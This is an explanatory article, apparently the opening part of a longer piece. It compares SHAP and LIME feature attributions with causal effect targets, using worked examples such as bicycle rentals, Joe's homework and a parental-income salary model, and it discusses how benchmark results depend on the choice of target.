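# Testing causal explanation methods against SHAP and LIME on true causal effects

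## Causal effects, counterfactuals and feature attributions

Feature attribution methods, such as the popular SHAP and LIME, explain a machine-learning model by scoring how much each input feature contributed to a prediction. Causal and counterfactual explanation methods address the related question of what would change if a feature took a different value. Researchers who compare the two families usually want to know whose scores come closer to a true causal effect, but the comparison means little unless they specify which effect. The terms for doing so come largely from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and one small example can introduce most of them.

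*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) uses a simplified example of a model that predicts how many bicycles people in a city will rent on a given day. The model receives two features, season and temperature, but computes its prediction from temperature alone. In the world, season causes temperature. How much did season matter to the prediction for a cold day in January?

How much season mattered to a model's rental prediction for a winter day depends on what we mean by "mattered". If we change "winter" to "summer" in the model's input and keep the temperature the same, the prediction does not change, so season did not matter at all in that sense. But season could also be said to matter a great deal, because a day in July would have been warmer and the model would have predicted more rentals. A third approach is to compare average predictions for summer and winter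 days, which shows that summer predictions are higher but not why. The manager of the rental scheme may only care how season affects actual rentals, including through tourists and dark evenings, which the model has no data on. A score that is right for one of these purposes can be badly wrong for another.

### Graphs and equations

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to those it directly causes. The graph here is season → temperature → prediction. Pearl (2009) points out in *Causal inference in statistics* that leaving an arrow out is a stronger assumption than drawing one. Drawing an arrow only allows for a direct effect, whose strength the data may settle, while leaving one out assumes there is none. This graph has no arrow from season to the prediction, so it represents season as affecting the prediction only through temperature.

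A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable, giving it as a function of its direct causes and a noise term that stands for everything else. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, also require that the noise terms be independent of one another and that the arrows never form a loop. With invented numbers, and season equal to 0 in winter and 1 in summer, the bicycle example becomes:

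$$\text{temperature} = 5 + 15 \times \text{season} + \text{noise}$$
$$\text{prediction} = 1000 + 200 \times \text{temperature}$$

Going from winter to summer raises the temperature by 15 degrees, which raises the prediction by 15 × 200 = 3,000 rentals. This is the total effect of season on the prediction. The direct effect, with temperature held fixed, is zero. Temperature is a mediator because season affects the prediction through it. So the first two answers above were both correct, one for the total effect and the other for the direct effect.

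We cannot determine the direction of causal arrows from data alone, however large the sample. Heskes and colleagues show this with two pairs of features that have the same joint distribution but different causal structures. In the bicycle example, the first feature is season and the second is temperature, and season drives temperature. In the hotel example, where the model predicts occupancy, the first feature is temperature and the second is season, so the second feature drives the first. Both models use only the second feature. Intervening on the first feature changes the average prediction in the bicycle example but not in the hotel example, because changing the temperature does not change the season. Pearl's general rule is that every causal conclusion rests on some causal assumption that observational data cannot test.

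### Conditioning and intervening

Conditioning on a temperature of 25 degrees means selecting the days when the temperature happened to be 25. Intervening means setting the temperature to 25 from outside, which Pearl writes as do(temperature = 25). In the equations, we replace the line for temperature with the constant 25 and leave every other line unchanged. Nobody can set a city's temperature, but we can still use the equations to calculate the effect of doing so.

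Conditioning and intervening can give different answers when a variable and the outcome share a cause. Most 25-degree days fall in summer. Suppose summer also brings tourists who rent bicycles whatever the weather. Season is then a confounder, a common cause of temperature and actual rentals, and anyone who compares hot days with cold days will attribute the tourists' rentals to temperature. Under do(temperature = 25), the arrow from season to temperature is removed, so temperature no longer carries information about whether tourists are in town. Nothing in the graph causes season, so conditioning on season and intervening on it give the same answer.

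Temperature can also be a collider, a common effect of two variables. Warm fronts and summer both raise it, though over a whole year fronts and seasons might be unrelated. Among days at 13 degrees, however, a December day was mild for the time of year and an October day was, if anything, chilly, so the season helps predict whether a warm front passed. Conditioning on the collider has made two unrelated causes look related. Pearl gives the example of two independent coin tosses. If we are told that at least one coin landed tails, learning that the first landed heads tells us that the second landed tails.

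This is why "holding temperature fixed" needs care. For a direct effect, the analyst has to fix the mediator by intervention, and selecting cases that share a value of it will not do. Pearl's example is sex discrimination in hiring. Suppose sex affects qualifications, some unmeasured background factor affects both qualifications and hiring, and the employer pays no attention to sex. Comparing men and women with equal qualifications still links sex to the background factor, and through it to hiring, and the employer looks biased. Setting qualifications by intervention creates no such link. For a change in *X* from *x* to *x′*, with the mediator *Z* set to *z*, the controlled direct effect on *Y* is

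$$E[Y \mid do(x'), do(z)] - E[Y \mid do(x), do(z)]$$

and the total effect is the same expression without do(*z*). When the equations are not linear, the direct effect can depend on the value chosen for *z*, so a benchmark has to state that too.

### Counterfactuals for a single case

*Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) distinguishes interventions, which give average effects over a population, from counterfactuals, which concern a specific unit. A structural counterfactual is what would have happened to one unit if a variable had been different and that unit's noise terms had stayed the same. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, computes it in three steps: abduction, action and prediction.

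A small case in *Spatio-Temporal Graphical Counterfactuals* (2024) has numbers for all three. A set of lecture slides, University of Lübeck's *Counterfactuals*, attaches a story to the same numbers, about a student named Joe. Encouragement (*X*) affects homework (*H*), and both affect the exam score (*Y*):

$$X = U_X, \qquad H = 0.5X + U_H, \qquad Y = 0.7X + 0.4H + U_Y$$

Joe had *X* = 0.5, *H* = 1 and *Y* = 1.5. What would he have scored with twice the homework?

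1. Infer the noise. Joe's *U_X* is 0.5, his *U_H* is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and his *U_Y* is 1.5 − 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.75.
2. Change the variable. Replace the equation for homework with *H* = 2.
3. Recompute. The score is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.75 = 1.90.

If the noise terms are also independent and Gaussian with mean zero, and encouragement and homework each have variance one, then students who happen to do two units of homework have an average encouragement of 1, which raises their scores separately from the homework.

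| Question | Score at *H* = 2 | Change from *H* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning: students observed at this level | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| Intervening: every student set to this level | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Counterfactual: Joe, with his own noise | 1.90 | 0.40 |

Conditioning nearly doubles the apparent benefit of homework, because encouragement confounds it. The last two rows show the same change only because the equations are linear. If homework and encouragement interacted, Joe's gain could differ from the average gain.

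No experiment could have confirmed Joe's 1.90, since he sat the exam only once. Pearl makes the same point about patients, since no patient can both receive a treatment and go without it. A trained model is easier to study because anyone can run it again on a changed input. But we still need the equations to work out how the other features would have responded to the change, which is a large part of the appeal of simulated data, where the equations are known.

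A nearest counterfactual is the smallest change to an input that flips the model's decision, such as the smallest rise in income that would get a refused loan approved. Methods that search for it usually don't use a causal graph and, as Heskes and colleagues note, ignore that changing one feature may change another.

### Feature attributions and the Shapley formula

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define a feature attribution as a vector, with one number per feature, that distributes credit or blame for a prediction among the inputs. They distinguish this from a causal feature effect, which is how the prediction would change under an outside intervention on the feature. They warn that most attribution methods compute associations relative to some reference distribution. These associations are causal only under assumptions that authors rarely state.

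SHAP, which comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, takes its rule for sharing out credit from cooperative game theory. Let *N* be a set of *n* players and *v(S)* the payoff that a group *S* can earn without the others. The Shapley value of player *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

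The term in brackets is what *i* adds when it joins the group *S*. The fraction in front is the share of all possible joining orders in which exactly the members of *S* join before *i*.

Suppose Ana and Ben run a market stall. Ana alone would earn 40 euros, Ben alone 20, the two together 100, and an empty stall nothing. If Ana arrives first, she adds 40, and if she arrives second, she adds 100 − 20 = 80. Each order has weight one half, so her Shapley value is 60. Ben adds 20 if he arrives first and 100 − 40 = 60 if he arrives second, so his is 40. The two values add up to 100, the stall's total earnings. Likewise, the scores of a model's features add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, usually the average prediction.

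Sending Ana home from the shared stall lowers the payoff by 80, and putting her in the empty one raises it by 40. Her Shapley value of 60 averages these changes and is not the effect of any single thing she could do. Even with a perfectly causal payoff, then, a Shapley value need not equal the effect of one intervention, and anyone scoring SHAP against such an effect has to allow for the difference.

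For a model, the players are features and *v(S)* is the expected output when only the features in *S* are known. The choice of how to treat the remaining features affects the attributions. The formula gives zero to a player who never changes any group's payoff, so whether season gets zero in the bicycle example depends on whether *v* includes its influence on temperature.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) computes LIME scores by perturbing the input many times and running the model on each perturbed copy. It then fits a sparse linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original input, and uses the coefficients as the scores.

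### Causal fidelity

Causal fidelity is how closely an explanation's scores match a stated causal effect in size, sign or order. The natural reference for an explanation of one prediction is the effect in that case, and for an explanation of the model's general behaviour it is the average effect over the population. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for explanations of text models, sets up its tests this way.

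An explanation can get the sign and order of effects right but their sizes wrong, or get the sizes roughly right but a sign wrong. Suppose three features have true effects of 6, 2 and −1. An explanation with scores of 0.6, 0.2 and −0.1 has every sign and the whole order right, but every size is too small by a factor of ten. Scores of 6, 3 and 1 are much closer, with an average error of 1.0 against 2.7, but the third has the wrong sign. Correlation is barely affected by either error, at 1 for the first explanation and above 0.99 for the second. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists both correlation and average absolute error as ways to check importance scores against measured intervention effects, and it seems wise to report both. A looser standard is order-faithfulness, which Gat and colleagues define in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated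 Counterfactuals* (2023). It requires that when an explanation ranks one change above another, the higher-ranked change has the larger true effect. The scores need not be proportional to the effects, which makes this a fairer test for methods whose scores have no natural unit.

The word "stated" in the definition matters because much of the literature refers to faithfulness, the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input, and this leaves open how to measure it. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines three established measures. Infidelity is the error in using the scores to predict how the output changes under perturbation. Sufficiency is how far the prediction falls when only the selected features remain, and comprehensiveness is how far it falls when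 they are deleted. The paper shows that any two of these measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. It attributes this to the measures setting different requirements for an explanation, which seems right. A claim of "higher faithfulness" is therefore incomplete without the comparison it is based on.

Predictive accuracy does not measure an explanation's fidelity to effects on either the model's output or the outcome. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. If deleting the word shifts the model's output, the explanation has good fidelity to the effect on the model. It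 still has no fidelity to the effect on the outcome, because deleting a word from a header does not change what the post is about. This problem was not visible in the accuracy figure. A wrong prediction also does not imply a bad explanation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on language models that explain their own answers, notes that a model can answer incorrectly and still explain faithfully how it reached the answer.

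Plausibility, meaning how convincing people find an explanation, is another separate property. Jacovi and Goldberg, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), describe a system in which a separate text generator learns from human-written explanations to produce similar ones. Its explanations may well persuade readers, but nothing ties them to how the model reached its decision. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when explanations have legal consequences. With lower stakes, people could also mistake a plausible explanation of the bicycle model for a faithful one. Most people would expect season to get a large score, but the correct score for its direct effect on that model is zero.

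## Choosing which causal effect to use as the standard

The choice of causal effect can decide which method wins a comparison. In the bicycle example, an explanation that gives season no credit matches the direct effect exactly but misses the total effect of 3,000 rentals.

### Three targets

Suppose feature *j* changes from *x_j* to *x′_j*. Let *f* be the model, *Y* the real outcome and *X_{−j}* the other features. The direct effect on the model is

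$$E[f(x'_j, X_{-j})] - E[f(x_j, X_{-j})]$$

where the other features keep their usual distribution. The total effect on the model lets them respond to the change:

$$E[f(X) \mid do(X_j = x'_j)] - E[f(X) \mid do(X_j = x_j)]$$

The effect on the outcome has the real quantity in place of the model's output:

$$E[Y \mid do(X_j = x'_j)] - E[Y \mid do(X_j = x_j)]$$

Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, use an example in which parents' income *P* affects school funding *F*, and both affect graduates' starting salary *S*. Income is spread evenly between 0 and 1.5, and

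$$F = 2P^3 + \text{noise}, \qquad S = F - P^2 + \text{noise}$$

Raising income from 0.5 to 1 raises funding by 2 × (1 − 0.125) = 1.75. The extra funding raises salary by 1.75, while the direct effect of income lowers it by 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, so the total effect on salary is +1.00. Suppose we fit a linear model to a large sample, with income and funding as inputs. Its coefficients are about −0.68 for income and 0.80 for funding. The direct effect of the same income change on the model's output is −0.68 × 0.5 = −0.34, and the total effect is −0.34 + 0.80 × 1.75 = 1.06.

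If the standard is the direct effect, an explanation that scores the change at −0.3 is more accurate than one that scores it at +1. By either of the other standards, the −0.3 score is much less accurate and has the wrong sign. The direct effect also depends on the trained model. The random forest that Loftus and colleagues fitted predicts higher salaries for higher incomes at the same funding, although the direct effect of income in the equations is negative.

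Published comparisons depend on the target in the same way. In *FADO*, Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to estimate effects on the outcome directly from a table of data. Across eight kinds of simulated data, its estimates had correlations of 0.79 to 0.98 with the true effects, compared with 0.34 to 0.64 for SHAP. This is good evidence against using SHAP to decide what to intervene on, but it is little evidence about which method better explains a model. FADO doesn't take a model as input, so two very different models trained on the same table would have identical FADO scores.

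The ranking of features can change with the target, even with the same scoring algorithm. Georgiades and Varnava (2026), in *CAS*, applied SHAP to a model of how long people in a Pennsylvania experiment stayed unemployed and to a model of how much a re-employment bonus changed that time for different people. Having exactly one dependant ranked 13th in importance for the length of unemployment and 2nd for the effect of the bonus. Nobody knows the true effects in this dataset, so the result shows that the two targets give different rankings but not that either ranking is correct.

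Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, conclude that researchers should not benchmark methods against each other unless the methods are known to target the same notion of relevance. This seems slightly too strict, because people use SHAP to choose interventions, and scoring it against effects on the outcome measures how far it misleads them. Researchers just have to state that this is what the benchmark measures.

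### One case or a population average

Each target has a version for a single case and a version for the population. For the direct effect on the model, the single-case version is f(x′_j, x_{−j}) − f(x_j, x_{−j}), which takes two runs of the model. The other targets are harder, because a structural counterfactual needs the noise terms for that case. Georgiades and Varnava use a compromise, the average effect on the outcome among people with the same recorded features:

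$$E[Y(a_1) - Y(a_0) \mid X = x]$$

Here *Y(a)* is the outcome a person would have under action *a*. This is more specific than a population average, but two people with the same recorded features can still respond differently.

Averages can also hide effects completely. Some staircase lights have a switch at each end, and flipping either switch always changes the light. If the upstairs switch is up half the time, putting the downstairs switch up turns the light on in half the cases and off in the other half. The downstairs switch then has an average effect of zero, even though flipping it changes the light every time. Raskutti and colleagues use the same function, exclusive-or, to show that a feature can be unrelated to an outcome on its own and still matter once we know another feature.

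Averaging absolute effects avoids the cancellation, but we still have to choose whether to convert effects to shares before or after combining them across people. Suppose action A has an effect of 1 on each of ten people, while action B has an effect of 20 on one of them and none on the rest. If we calculate each person's shares first and then average them, A gets about 90% of the credit. If we add up the effects first, B gets two thirds. Georgiades and Varnava define a global score of each kind, the first for what is typically important to individuals and the second for what accounts for most of the effect in the population.

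### Model inputs and real-world features

The longest-running dispute about SHAP's target is about what an intervention on a feature changes. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) distinguishes the true features of an object from the inputs fed to the algorithm. The two normally have the same values, but an analyst can type "summer" into the bicycle model on a day in January.

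On this view, the inputs cause the model's output and do not cause one another, whatever the true features do in the world. If we set the inputs in a group *T* to chosen values, the remaining inputs keep their usual joint distribution, including any correlations among themselves. Writing *Ŷ* for the model's output, this gives

$$E[\hat{Y} \mid do(X_T = x_T)] = E[f(x_T, X_{\text{rest}})]$$

The right-hand side is the value function of marginal SHAP. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with a conditional expectation and used the marginal one as an easier approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal expectation is the right quantity and that trying to bring it closer to the conditional one is a mistake. One of their reasons is that conditional SHAP can give credit to an input the model doesn't use, such as a duplicate of one it does. Their argument also requires no causal graph of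 the real world, which is a considerable practical advantage.

Heskes and colleagues agree that the value function should use interventions, but they want to intervene on the real-world features. Marginal Shapley values can only represent direct effects, so a root cause that works through other features, such as a genetic marker, gets no credit. They add that marginal SHAP gives the same explanation for a 13-degree day in autumn and one in winter, though only the winter day is warm for the time of year. Their causal Shapley values let the features downstream of an intervention respond, which requires knowing which features are downstream.

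Both sides are mathematically correct. Flaxman and colleagues point out that marginal SHAP agrees with interventions only in a flat graph, where no feature causes another. That graph is correct by construction for the fields on an input form, but it is false for seasons and temperatures. Someone debugging the bicycle model needs the flat graph, while a city planner who wants to know why winter forecasts are low needs one with the real causal links between features. Researchers still use both graphs. *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (2026), for example, uses the flat one, explicitly treating inputs as causes without parents.

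The direct effect has problems even as a description of a model. Sarpong and Commey cite Aas, Jullum and Løland's objection that marginal SHAP evaluates the model at combinations of inputs that real data never contain. A 30-degree day in January is one example. The direct effect can also depend on which variables the analyst includes. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) considers a classifier of face photographs and the concept "young". If "young" is the only concept, its direct effect equals its total effect. Adding grey hair and glasses as mediators reduces the direct effect, and including every visible sign of age would reduce it to zero. This matters less for a model with a fixed table of inputs, but a benchmark based on concepts should list the concepts it includes.

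Causal Shapley values still explain the model's output, *f(X)*. Do-Shapley values use the same kind of intervention but explain the real outcome, *Y*. The two are easy to confuse, and *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) treats the names as interchangeable. Martin and Haufe show why they are not, using a model with two inputs, one of which is an effect of the outcome. Causal Shapley values gave the other input a negative score, although it is irrelevant to the outcome. That score is reasonable as an explanation of the model, which does respond to the input, but wrong as an explanation of the outcome.

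### Two experiments with different winners

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP depends on the application. They ran two experiments, and each method performed better in one of them.

The first experiment used loans from the peer-to-peer lender LendingClub. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict default and ranked each applicant's features by their Shapley values. They then set up to ten features to their average values, one at a time in ranked order. The faster the predicted log odds of default fell, the better the method scored. Marginal SHAP did far better than conditional SHAP, which spreads credit to correlated features that the model may barely use.

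This result was close to guaranteed. For a linear model with coefficient *β_j* and feature average *μ_j*, the marginal SHAP score is

$$\phi_j = \beta_j (x_j - \mu_j)$$

which is exactly how much the log odds fall when *x_j* moves to its average. No other ranking could have done better on this test. It confirms that marginal SHAP measures the direct effect on the model, but it doesn't show that the changes would help an applicant. Age was among the features, and nobody can set their age to the average. Nor did the test check whether the changes would make anyone more likely to repay.

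In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues used real gene activity measurements from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia. They picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random as the causal ones and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear model that drives many coefficients to zero, and ranked the genes by their average absolute Shapley value. They judged each ranking by how many of the 40 causal genes it had found at each point down the list. Marginal and conditional SHAP both beat a random ordering, and conditional SHAP did better than marginal SHAP.

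The likely reason is that a Lasso tends to keep only some genes from a correlated group and may drop a causal one. Marginal SHAP gives a dropped gene zero, while conditional SHAP gives it some of the credit. Suppose two genes have a correlation of 0.9, the model uses only the wrong one with a coefficient of 1, and both are one standard deviation above average. Conditional SHAP then gives 0.45 to the causal gene and 0.55 to the wrong one. Conditional SHAP was therefore better at producing candidates for further testing. The experiment did not score the size or sign of any effect, so it does not show that conditional SHAP is better at estimating causal effects.

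Changing the model worked about as well as switching from marginal to conditional SHAP. Chen and colleagues replaced the Lasso with an Elastic Net, which spreads its coefficients over correlated genes, and marginal SHAP then recovered more causal genes than it had with the Lasso. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while estimating the quantities needed for conditional SHAP took six hours.

### When effects on the model are also effects on the outcome

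Effects on the model are much easier to measure than effects on the outcome. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, set out when the first can stand in for the second. They start from Pearl's back-door adjustment formula, which gives an effect on the outcome from observational data:

$$E[Y \mid do(X_j = x_j)] = \int E[Y \mid x_j, x_{-j}]\, dP(x_{-j})$$

If the model's output *f(x)* equals the average outcome at *x*, the right-hand side is *E[f(x_j, X_{−j})]*, the same expression as in the direct effect on the model.

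The formula holds only under three conditions. First, the other inputs must block every back-door path, meaning every non-causal path between the feature and the outcome that starts with an arrow into the feature. In practice, this mostly means accounting for common causes. Second, the other inputs must not include anything downstream of the feature, which rules out mediators. Third, the model must match the average outcome at every combination of inputs in the integral, including rare ones. Under these conditions, no other input responds to the feature, so the feature's total effect on the model is also the same and all three targets agree.

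We can test these conditions in the salary example because we know its equations. The table uses linear models fitted to a large sample and models that match the average outcome exactly.

| Change | Model's inputs | Model | Direct effect on the model | Effect on the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income from 0.5 to 1 | Income, funding | Linear | −0.34 | 1.00 |
| Income from 0.5 to 1 | Income, funding | Exact | −0.75 | 1.00 |
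| Income from 0.5 to 1 | Income | Linear | 1.28 | 1.00 |
| Income from 0.5 to 1 | Income | Exact | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Funding up by 1 | Funding | Linear | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Funding up by 1 | Income, funding | Linear | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Funding up by 1 | Income, funding | Exact | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Even a model that fits perfectly gives the wrong total effect for income if funding is among its inputs, because funding is a mediator. But income must be an input when estimating the effect of funding, because income is a confounder. No single model therefore gives the right answer for both features. Features often cause one another, so this is a serious problem for anyone who wants to read one model's SHAP scores as a list of effects on the outcome.

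In real data, we usually can't check the conditions. Zhao and Hastie trained three models to predict house prices in 506 areas of Boston and looked at the effect of air pollution. In all three, predicted prices hardly change until pollution reaches a fairly high level, around 0.67 on the dataset's scale, and then drop. To read this causally, Zhao and Hastie assume that pollution causes none of the other inputs and that those inputs block every back-door path. They leave open whether the drop is causal or due to remaining confounding. The first assumption is also open to doubt, because pollution may drive richer people away and so change the share of lower-class residents, which is one of the inputs. Because all three models were trained on the same inputs, their agreement doesn't help rule out either problem.

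A model can predict an outcome very accurately from an input that the outcome causes, even though changing that input would not change the outcome. Zhao and Hastie give the example of a teacher who predicts hours of study from grades. Adding a few points to a student's grade raises the prediction but not the hours studied. Flaxman and colleagues produced an extreme case by adding a noisy copy of the outcome to data from a randomised e-mail marketing experiment. The classifier scored 0.998 out of 1 on a standard accuracy measure (AUC), and SHAP ranked the copy first. That ranking correctly described the classifier, but changing the copy would not bring anyone to the website. FADO also gave the copy a large effect, even though it is meant to estimate causal effects.

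High accuracy isn't sufficient even without such an input. In a simulation from *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026), models gave substantial weight to a personnel variable that had no causal link to the target but was correlated with it through size. The models predicted the test data well, but their estimates for what-if questions were poor.

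The conditions are easier to meet if the question is only which features are direct causes. In *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) prove that the average change in a model's output when one feature changes and the others stay the same is non-zero exactly for the direct causes of the outcome. The proof assumes that the model reproduces the outcome's probabilities exactly, no direct cause is missing, no input is an effect of the outcome, and the data show no independence that the causal graph does not imply. Mediators can stay, since the target is now a direct effect. Non-zero results are more reliable than zeros because opposite effects can cancel, as they did with the staircase light.

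Cheng and colleagues also tested the effect of missing direct causes by hiding some in simulations with 40 variables. The hidden causes had no observed parent or child among the inputs. With two hidden, a logistic regression was 79% accurate and its non-zero effects recovered 83% of the direct causes. With six hidden, accuracy fell to 65% and recovery to 70%. But models with equal accuracy can differ in how well they recover direct causes. On simulated car-insurance data, a logistic regression and a random forest were both 98.6% accurate. The six features with the largest effects on the logistic regression all represented direct causes of the claim cost, while features representing accident severity, an indirect cause, ranked fourth and fifth for the random forest.

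### From question to target

The right target depends on what the user wants to do with the answer, and the more ambitious questions require more causal knowledge.

| User's question | Target | What the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs does this model respond to? | Direct effect on the model, averaged | The model and typical inputs |
| Which entry on this form raised the applicant's risk score? | Direct effect on the model, one case | The model and a comparison value |
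| How would predictions change if this feature changed in the world? | Total effect on the model | The model and a causal graph of the features |
| Which features are worth testing in an experiment? | Whether each feature affects the outcome at all | Data with few missing causes |
| Would changing this feature improve results? | Effect on the outcome, averaged over the people concerned | An experiment, or a causal graph that includes the outcome |
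| Would this patient have recovered without the drug? | Structural counterfactual for the outcome | A full structural causal model |

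## What SHAP and LIME compute

SHAP and LIME both run the model on altered copies of an input and fit a simple formula to the outputs. Lundberg and Lee write the formula for both methods as

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{M} \phi_j z_j$$

Here *M* is the number of features, and *z_j* is 1 if a copy keeps feature *j* unchanged and 0 otherwise. The coefficient *φ_j* is feature *j*'s score. The two methods differ in how they alter the input and weight the copies, so their scores for the same prediction can differ in size and even in sign.

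### SHAP step by step

KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that works with any model, explains a prediction in four steps.

1. Choose coalitions. A coalition *S* is a set of features that keep their values from the input. There are 2^M of them, so with more than a few features the software only tries a sample.
2. Fill in the missing features. Take their values from a row of a background dataset, usually a sample of the training data, and repeat this with many rows.
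3. Average the model's outputs over those rows. The average is the coalition's payoff, *v(S)*.
4. Solve a weighted regression. Find the scores that minimise

$$\sum_{S} w(S)\Bigl[v(S) - \phi_0 - \sum_{j \in S} \phi_j\Bigr]^2, \qquad w(S) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}$$

With four features, each coalition of one or three features has a weight of 1/4, and each coalition of two has a weight of 1/8. The empty and full coalitions have infinite weight, so the software treats them as constraints. *φ_0* must equal the average prediction over the background, and *φ_0* plus all the scores must equal the prediction being explained.

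Lundberg and Lee prove that the regression with these weights returns the Shapley values. For Ana and Ben's market stall, the regression fits each person's score to what that person earns alone, minimising (40 − *φ_A*)² + (20 − *φ_B*)² subject to *φ_A* + *φ_B* = 100. The solution is 60 for Ana and 40 for Ben, as before.

Twenty features have just over a million coalitions, so with 100 background rows, the full calculation for a single explanation would take more than 100 million model runs. For models built from decision trees, the SHAP software has a much faster exact algorithm.

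### Marginal and conditional value functions

Step 2 fills in the missing values without checking whether they fit the values that the copy keeps. This gives the marginal value function, while the conditional one uses only cases that match the known features:

$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S) = E[f(x_S, X_{\text{rest}})]$$
$$v_{\text{conditional}}(S) = E[f(x_S, X_{\text{rest}}) \mid X_S = x_S]$$

Janzing and colleagues show the difference with a model that has two inputs and uses only the first, so *f* = *x₁*. Both inputs are 0 or 1, each half the time, and *x₂* always equals *x₁*. For the input (1, 1), the payoffs are:

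| Known features | Marginal payoff | Conditional payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| *x₁* | 1 | 1 |
| *x₂* | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Under marginal SHAP, *x₂* never changes the payoff, so it scores 0 and *x₁* scores 1/2. Under conditional SHAP, learning that *x₂* = 1 also reveals that *x₁* = 1. *x₂* therefore adds 1/2 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so both features score 1/4. The marginal score of 0 is correct for the direct effect of *x₂* on the model, while the conditional score of 1/4 measures how informative *x₂* is about the output.

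Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from health survey data, leaving out body mass index. Conditional SHAP still gave body mass index some importance, because it is correlated with features that the model does use. They suggest that conditional SHAP could similarly reveal a model's implicit reliance on a sensitive feature that its developers had excluded, although a simple correlation analysis could do this too.

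Marginal SHAP has a different weakness. To value *x₁* alone in the example, it averages *f*(1, 1) and *f*(1, 0), and the second combination never occurs. Nothing in the training data constrains the model there. Consider a second model:

$$f(x) = x_1 + 10\,x_1(1 - x_2)$$

The second model agrees with the first on every real case, because the extra term is zero whenever *x₁* = *x₂*. For the input (1, 1), however, its marginal scores are 3 and −2.5 instead of 1/2 and 0. These scores correctly reflect how the model behaves on inputs such as (1, 0), where it would output 11, but they are a poor guide to its predictions on real cases. Conditional SHAP gives both models 1/4 and 1/4, provided it has the right conditional distribution, which is hard to estimate when there are many features.

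### What "interventional SHAP" means in the software

The SHAP software calls marginal SHAP "interventional". Its documentation describes this option as handling dependencies between features "according to the rules dictated by causal inference" and cites Janzing and colleagues. The name is accurate for interventions on the model's inputs but not for interventions in the world. The option uses no causal graph, so including "interventional SHAP" in a comparison does not count as testing a graph-based method.

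The setting can also change without the user noticing. Since version 0.47, the default for tree models has been "auto", which uses the interventional option if the user supplies background data. Otherwise, it uses "tree_path_dependent", which follows the branches of each tree and weights each branch by how many training examples went down it. Two researchers who write that they used SHAP's defaults may therefore have used different value functions. The units can also differ, since scores for a two-class XGBoost model are in log odds by default. A benchmark should report the option, the background data and the output scale.

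### LIME step by step

Ribeiro and colleagues define a LIME explanation as the simple model *g* that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,[f(z) - g(z')]^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here *z* is an altered copy of the input *x*, and *z′* is a simplified description of that copy, such as which words it keeps. *D* measures the distance between the copy and the original, and the kernel width *σ* sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The penalty *Ω* limits the complexity of the explanation. For text, the procedure is:

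1. Perturb the input by deleting random words.
2. Run the model on each copy.
3. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original.
4. Select *K* words with a Lasso, then fit their coefficients by weighted least squares.

A word's score is roughly how much keeping it adds to the output, averaged over copies that lack various other words.

The standard software works differently on tables of numbers. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, analyse its default settings, which divide each feature's range into four bins, each holding a quarter of the training data. For every copy, LIME picks a random bin for each feature and draws a value from it. The simplified feature *z′_j* is 1 if the value falls in the same bin as the original and 0 otherwise. The closeness weight depends only on how many features changed bins.

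With a wide kernel, their formula for the score simplifies to

$$\beta_j = E[f \mid \text{same bin}] - E[f \mid \text{other bins}]$$

where the averages are over LIME's own samples. The default score is therefore a contrast between one quarter of a feature's range and the other three quarters, and it is not a slope. Two inputs whose features all fall in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. Turning off the bins makes LIME fit the features' numerical values instead, and its coefficients are then close to the model's local slopes.

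LIME also queries the model on combinations of feature values that never occur, because it draws each feature separately and so breaks every correlation in the data. Marginal SHAP at least keeps the correlations among the missing features when it fills them in from whole background rows.

### Contributions and slopes

A linear model shows most clearly what the scores measure. Let

$$f(x) = a + \sum_k b_k x_k$$

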